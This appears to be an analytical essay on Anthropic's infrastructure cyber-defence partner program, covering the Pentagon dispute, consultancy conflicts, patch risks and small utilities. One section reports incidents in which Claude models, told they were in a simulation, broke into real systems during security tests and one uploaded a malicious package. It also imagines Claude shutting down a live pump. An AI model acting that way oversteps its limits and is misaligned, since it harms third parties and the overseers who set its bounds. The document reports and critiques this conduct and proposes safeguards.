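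On 27 February, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts to protect national security. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company saw "no choice but to challenge" the designation in court.

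For contractors, the most important question in the dispute was which uses of Claude the label covered. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. The law behind the letter, 10 USC 3252, requires the least restrictive measure that will protect the supply chain. On Amodei's reading, a contractor could keep using Claude for its own accounts or for a city waterworks, even if it also worked for the military.

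Amodei was an interested party, but his argument relied on the wording of the law and the letter. Even so, a contractor with billions of dollars in government work might have stopped using Claude altogether to avoid a dispute with its largest customer. Separating Pentagon work from other work can also be difficult. A firm that built Claude into a monitoring product would need another version for the Pentagon, and staff who moved between projects would have to remember which tools each one allowed.

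On 4 March, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI, sent a letter expressing concern about using such a designation in a "procurement dispute". ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* notes that the letter did not name Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic, but OpenAI would have gained from a competitor's exclusion.

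Dragos also has government contracts, and its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, told Bloomberg on 23 March that it would not drop Claude without a formal order. Lee said he did not know all the details, but that the decision looked like a "knee-jerk reaction". His statement left room to obey an order, and on Amodei's reading of the law, Dragos could continue to use Claude outside its Pentagon contracts.

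By 8 April, a federal court in Northern California had issued an injunction suspending the designation, ASIS International reported. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms*. He called Mythos a "separate national security moment". Seven other AI firms had reached agreements with the Pentagon, but Anthropic had not.

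An injunction like this is usually temporary, and a higher court can lift it, so a contractor has to check the status of the case before using Claude in a Pentagon contract. Military customers may also be reluctant to use the software despite the court order.

Other parts of the government were more willing to work with Anthropic. In April, Axios reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos despite the blacklist. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so it is hard to believe that everyone in the department thought Anthropic's models were too dangerous to use. Amodei also met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary that month, and both sides called the meeting productive.

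By October, Anthropic's relationship with civilian agencies had clearly improved. On the day it launched the Cyber Mission, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal science program. On 27 October it announced a 40% discount on Claude for government buyers through the General Services Administration, the agency that arranges many federal purchases. Both announcements appear on Anthropic's *Partnerships* page. Booz Allen could therefore do a lot of civilian government work with Claude, such as protecting a federal dam or a city's water supply, even if the Pentagon remains closed to Claude.

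### Advice from firms that also sell Claude

If a utility asks whether it needs AI to protect its plant, a consultancy that has trained 30,000 people on Claude has an obvious incentive to say yes. The cheapest useful advice, such as disconnecting a modem or turning a PLC's key switch to "run", brings the consultancy little further work.

AI companies depend on consultancies to reach large customers. The Next Web's report on the partner network describes them as a channel that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have spent years building. Anthropic committed $100 million to its own network, so it presumably expects consultants to win customers. It claims that its share of the business market rose from 24% to 40% after it partnered with Accenture, but many other things changed over the same period, so the increase does not prove that consultants persuaded anyone.

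The firms can reasonably answer that they also sell other models. PwC works with Google and Cohere, and Booz Allen with OpenAI, so neither has to recommend Claude when a competitor's model would do the job better. This weakens the objection that they will favour Anthropic, but it does little to address the worry that they will favour AI over a simpler repair, because each of those partnerships also depends on selling AI.

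Accenture has the most serious conflict of interest. It uses Claude heavily and helps customers adopt it, and Anthropic will pay it to evaluate Claude's safety. A harsh evaluation could damage a product its consultants rely on. Accenture also controls Dragos, so its advice on monitoring software could favour its own subsidiary.

Anthropic has publicly acknowledged part of this problem. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding for independent evaluation, but decided to pay Accenture directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models whatever the evaluators find. This answer is candid about evaluation but doesn't cover the advice Accenture gives to a utility. Paying for the work directly is defensible as a temporary measure, provided Accenture can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic.

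Auditing has stricter rules. American law bars auditors, including Deloitte and PwC, from selling many kinds of consulting, such as the design of financial systems, to the public companies they audit. Federal purchasing rules generally stop a contractor from supplying a system if it wrote the specification, which should limit the conflict in some of Booz Allen's government work. A private utility or a small town has no such automatic protection when it hires someone to assess a plant.

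A utility can partly protect itself by separating the contracts. One firm can survey the plant and rank the risks after agreeing not to sell any of the remedies, and the utility can then invite other firms to do the repairs. This costs more because the repair firm has to learn the plant from the beginning. A utility that can afford only one firm could ask it to disclose any payments from suppliers and to name the cheapest effective remedy for each risk, including remedies that don't use AI.

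## How the partners' work fits together and where it falls short

A utility that hires one of the consultancies will probably also use products from other founding partners, because no single partner covers a whole plant. The table compares all eleven. A dash marks a partner with no known public statement about its role in the program. The last column includes uses of Claude unrelated to operational technology (OT).

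| Partner | Main function | Where in the plant it acts | Stated contribution to the program | Documented use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Consultancy and majority owner of Dragos | Whole sites, from survey to redesign | – | Coding, staff training and a paid evaluation of Claude itself |
| Booz Allen | Consultancy, mainly for the US government | Government networks and the OT connected to them | – | None known |
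| CrowdStrike | Endpoint protection | Office computers, servers and engineering workstations | – | Claude inside Falcon; search of 43 open-source products |
| Deloitte | Consultancy with a method for safety studies | The industrial process and its safety systems | – | Available to all staff |
| Dragos | Monitoring, threat research and incident response | Copied traffic, from the controllers up to the buffer zone | – | Search of its own products |
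| Hitachi | Grid and rail systems | Control centres, substations and signalling | Joining working groups and sharing OT expertise | Search of its own code; planned use in HMAX |
| Insane Cyber | Investigation software and a portable kit | Copied traffic and records from computers | – | None known |
| Nozomi Networks | Monitoring based on normal behaviour | Copied traffic, radio signals, workstations and a few controllers | Helping operators use AI safely | Member of Project Glasswing; no published results |
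| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls | The boundary between office and plant, and between parts of the plant | – | Search of its own code; optional in Cortex |
| PwC | Consultancy with auditing experience | Assessments and compliance records | – | Staff training and office work |
| Rockwell Automation | Controllers and the software that programs them | The controllers themselves | – | Exploring ways to find and fix flaws |

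Together, the partners cover most of the route an attacker could take from an office email to a pump. CrowdStrike protects the office computer and the engineering workstation, Palo Alto Networks guards the boundary between the office and plant networks, and Dragos or Nozomi monitors traffic on the plant network. Insane Cyber can investigate after an attack, and a consultancy can work out which of these services a plant needs.

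The partners are much less able to repair vulnerable equipment. Only Rockwell and Hitachi make industrial equipment, and usually only the manufacturer can change a controller's firmware. Siemens is not a founding partner, although American agencies warned in August about AI-written tools for attacking its controllers. A plant with Siemens equipment could get monitoring, firewall rules and advice through the program, but it would still depend on Siemens for a patch.

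Siemens works with one of the partners on research. With Palo Alto Networks and Idaho National Laboratory, it analysed data from more than 61,000 firewalls for a 2026 report on defending OT, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's podcast episode *From DC to Sacramento* (2026). Data on that scale can show what attackers are trying at the edge of a network, but it shows less about controllers connected to the internet without a firewall.

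Several partners sell much the same thing. Dragos and Nozomi compete directly, and Dragos' home page, *Your Partner in OT Cybersecurity*, also lists assessments, mock attacks and tabletop exercises, which the consultancies sell too. A small utility needs only one company for each job. Overlap can still help in an emergency if responders know more than one product. Channel Post MEA's *Nozomi Networks offers heightened cybersecurity without compromise* reported that Accenture's response staff were early participants in a Nozomi scheme that included training on Nozomi's products. It is unclear whether that arrangement continues now that Accenture controls Dragos.

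Only Hitachi and Nozomi have contributions on record, and neither has promised anything specific enough for an outsider to check. Most of the partners' documented work with Claude concerns their own software or offices. Anthropic told Sabin that several partners were already helping customers fix vulnerabilities with Claude, but the coverage names no plant where this has happened.

### Following one flaw through an invented utility

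In an invented example, a water utility with a dozen pump stations and one control engineer serves 40,000 people. Its asset inventory matches 200 published vulnerabilities. Dragos' range for flaws that need immediate action is 3–6%, so 6 to 12 of the 200 would be urgent if the utility's equipment were typical. About 136 could wait for planned maintenance, with compensating controls protecting the equipment in the meantime, and the rest would need only monitoring.

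One of the urgent flaws affects the programmable logic controller (PLC) at the main pump station. A specially formed message makes the PLC skip its password check, so an intruder on the network could replace the program that runs the pump. The flaw might go from discovery to repair like this:

1. In February, the PLC's maker gives Claude the firmware's source code, and Claude reports the flaw.
2. The maker's engineers confirm it by sending the message to a real PLC on a test bench.
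3. They write a patch, try it on every affected model and release it in May with a public advisory.
4. A monitoring company compares the advisory with the utility's inventory, finds the PLC and marks the flaw as urgent.
5. A firewall company sends its customers a rule that drops the dangerous message before it reaches the PLC. A consultancy checks that the rule does not block legitimate commands.
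6. Over the summer, the consultancy or the maker's service staff load the patch onto a spare PLC that runs a copy of the station's program.
7. In October, when demand for water falls, the utility stops the pump and installs the patch.

Partners could do most of the first six steps, but the last step depends on the utility. Its staff know when the town uses least water, how long the tank can supply it and who can work the valves by hand. If the tank holds eight hours' supply and the job takes three, the staff have five hours left to restore the old firmware if something goes wrong. A partner can help plan this, but the utility has to decide when to stop the pump and answer to its customers if the water runs out.

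Confirmation is also hard to speed up. For open-source software, Anthropic's new scanning service sends reports without human review, partly because some projects asked for everything the model found. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's long-term goal is to automate most of the sorting and patching of such flaws. That is more realistic for a program that can run on any computer than for firmware, which the maker has to test on the right device, with someone there to reset it when it crashes.

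The October date limits how much a faster search can help. If Claude shortens the maker's work from three months to one, the patch and the advisory come out in March, but the pump still doesn't stop until October. Attackers who read the advisory then have seven months to use the flaw instead of five, and the temporary firewall rule has to work for longer. The faster search may still be worthwhile, because somebody else could have found the flaw first and kept it secret. But if the utility has no suitable firewall, or a forgotten modem lets traffic around it, faster discovery could leave this pump in more danger.

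Policy researchers worry about the same problem on a larger scale. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that models are finding flaws at increasing rates while many systems stay unpatched for months or years. It recommends that governments sustain federal programs for fixing flaws and push for more secure software. These measures would help the utility more than another list of vulnerabilities would.

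A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the flaw. Anthropic said at the launch that state-backed attackers had spent years gaining footholds in infrastructure so that they could disrupt it. If one of them had changed the pump's program in April, the October patch would fix the flaw but might leave the altered program running. The utility would need to compare the program with a trusted backup before and after the update. Incident responders from Dragos or Insane Cyber could help if a backup exists.

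### Utilities outside the partners' customer lists

Unlike the invented utility, many real ones have no engineer, no inventory and no spare PLC. The smallest waterworks are unlikely to hire Accenture or buy a monitoring platform, so the program could do the most for utilities that already have the best protection.

Giving small utilities a model directly would not solve this. War on the Rocks points out that most water utilities lack the money for security teams and the systems to act quickly on a model's findings. A town clerk who received a list of 200 flaws would still need someone to sort it and someone to go to the pump station to make the fixes.

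Some benefits, such as Rockwell's patches, Dragos' free software and Anthropic's credits for state and local governments, reach utilities that have never dealt with a consultancy. But all of them take staff time to use, which a two-person waterworks may not have.

Other groups have tried to pay for that labour. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) describes DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference. It is seeking philanthropic grants to hire security companies for rural water systems. This addresses the shortage more directly than free software does, because the companies' staff can do work the utility cannot. But it depends on donors, and its founder said the federal government would ultimately need to step in.

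The objection mostly holds. Anthropic could weaken it by paying partners to serve a fixed number of small water utilities, or by asking them to do so in return for access to its models. It does not appear to have announced either. Until it does, the number of partners is a poor guide to how many of these utilities will get help.

### Engineering that leaves less for an attacker to reach

Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory raises a more basic objection. In an essay written before the October program, Steffenson compares ordinary cyber defence to a treadmill. Attackers improve, defenders catch up, and the cycle repeats at a higher cost. AI speeds up both sides, so defenders may work faster and still fall behind. On this view, the program mainly helps defenders keep up without ending the cycle.

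Steffenson recommends a method the laboratory calls Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, which focuses on what an intruder could do after getting in rather than on keeping every intruder out. Engineers first identify the functions that must not fail. They then trace exactly how the plant delivers each one and change the design so that a digital attack cannot cause the worst outcome.

An intruder who controls the PLC of a pump that adds chlorine to drinking water might run the pump at full speed and add a dangerous dose. Better passwords and monitoring make this less likely. Engineers could also feed the pump from a tank that staff refill each day, small enough that emptying it all at once would not harm anyone. The intruder could still cause trouble, but could not add more chlorine than the tank holds.

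This kind of protection has a large advantage over patching because it works against flaws nobody has found, including those a future model might discover. It also needs no subscription or analyst on duty at night, so it may suit small utilities better than anything the security companies sell.

However, redesign cannot replace the partners' work for many years. Plants would have to plan outages, buy equipment and retrain staff, and some functions are hard to protect mechanically. A grid dispatcher has to control distant circuit breakers, and no tank or valve can limit the effect of every harmful command. Steffenson's description of redesign as a one-time investment is a little optimistic, because owners change their plants, and a contractor who later adds a remote connection could undo part of the protection.

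Steffenson accepts that conventional defence remains necessary and writes that Project Glasswing "may buy time", so the practical disagreement is about how to spend the next part of a limited budget. Steffenson's argument is persuasive for the few failures that could poison or injure people, because the cost of a physical limit is easier to predict than the cost of defending against attackers indefinitely.

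The partners can do this work. Deloitte already uses its CyberPHA method to look for protections that would survive an attack on the control network, and Claude could help engineers trace which devices each protection depends on. But the program's stated purpose is to find and fix vulnerabilities, and the launch coverage does not mention redesign. If Anthropic judges the partners by the number of flaws they fix, they will have little reason to suggest design changes such as a smaller chlorine tank.

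### Patches that cause outages

Fixing flaws faster may cause some of the disruption it is meant to prevent. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, linked these failures indirectly to AI, because organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found and hurried patches can cause new faults.

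The evidence only partly supports this. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The clearest case is the National Security Agency's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to this kind of patching. One confirmed case is enough to take the risk seriously, especially after the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, but it does not show how often hurried patches fail.

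The more patches a utility installs, the greater its risk of an outage. If each of the invented utility's 200 flaws has its own patch, and each patch independently has a 1% chance of causing an outage, installing all 200 would bring an 87% chance of at least one outage. Installing only the 12 most urgent would bring an 11% chance. The real failure rate is unknown, and a plant could reduce it by testing, but a utility that rushes to install every patch may do itself more harm than an attacker would.

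Ranking flaws therefore helps prevent outages as well as save money. Plants rarely let updates install automatically, so they are more careful in this respect than many offices, but a large number of alarming advisories could make them less careful. A manager who hears that an AI model can turn a flaw into a working attack within hours may install the patch without first testing it for a week on the spare PLC.

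Temporary firewall rules can relieve some of that pressure, but they are changes too, so the utility should test each one before relying on it and know how to turn it off.

Before anyone installs a patch, the utility also needs to settle who will pay if the patch fails. Constantin reports that Anthropic caps its liability for OSS Scanner, its free service for open-source projects, at $1,000. That limit may be reasonable for a free report. If Anthropic used a similar limit in the infrastructure program, a utility whose pumps stopped would have to recover its losses from the partner or an insurer.

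### Claude's break-ins during tests

The fourth objection concerns Claude. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have downloaded it.

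In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed the configuration only partly. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they did not act as Anthropic wants them to. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but they gave it too little weight and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. British government testers reported a separate incident.

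The same mistake could do more harm in a plant. Suppose a consultancy tells Claude to attack a copy of a water utility's control network, but someone has left the copy connected to the real one by a cable. Claude finds a PLC and orders it to stop, which shuts down a working pump. The tank level on the screen may be changing as residents use water, and a careful engineer might take that as a sign that the system is real. The 2026 incidents suggest that Claude might notice the sign and continue anyway.

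Anthropic and its partners have a reasonable way to limit the risk in most of the program's work. Claude does not need a connection to a controller to search source code, compare an advisory with an inventory, or draft an exercise. A monitoring company can send Claude copies of network traffic through a one-way gateway. The main danger in these uses is bad advice, which an engineer can check before acting.

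The answer is less convincing for the mock attacks that Anthropic's top tier of access allows, because attacking is their purpose. The safest approach is to use a separate test plant, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did. That work, which Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page calls a proof of concept, provides no evidence that Claude is safe to use on a live network.

A utility should insist that the test system be physically separated from the real network where possible. Before an exercise, someone could unplug the link between them and then try to reach a working PLC from the test system. The utility should not rely on telling the model in writing that it is in a simulation, since the models in Anthropic's tests were told this and it was false. If a test on live equipment is unavoidable, a person should approve each command, and an operator at the pump should be able to take over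 by hand.

These incidents are a good reason to let Claude read far more than it can change. Keeping it out of plant security altogether would be a poor response, because attackers are already using AI against controllers and will not follow such a rule.

### OpenAI's scheme and the operators' alliance

Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers powerful models to approved defenders. It introduced its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, about two months before Project Glasswing began. Hitachi, which plans to join, describes its access as part of an OpenAI plan to strengthen important sectors in Japan.

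Trusted Access for Cyber is closer to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program than to the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, because the first two are both used to vet who may use a model for sensitive security work. The infrastructure program adds on-site engineers and threat research for a small group of companies. If the engineers spend substantial time with those companies, that could be the program's main advantage, because good models are becoming easier to access.

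Operators have also organised themselves. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which began in February and includes JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. Some operators had lost faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them, and the alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

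The alliance could supply operators, who have to decide when a plant can stop. None of the eleven founding partners of Anthropic's program joined mainly as an operator. A power company and a bank can also plan together for a day when both lose service, which a controller maker cannot do for them. But the alliance's named members are very large companies, so a small waterworks has no obvious place there either.

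The AI companies and the security industry have also asked for wider cooperation. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint warning with cloud providers, telecoms companies, banks and think tanks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and urged every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. They also asked organisations to set higher security standards for what they buy. For a utility, that could mean refusing a new PLC that accepts remote changes without a strong password. A small town may replace its PLCs only once in 15 years, so a poor choice now could last until the 2040s.
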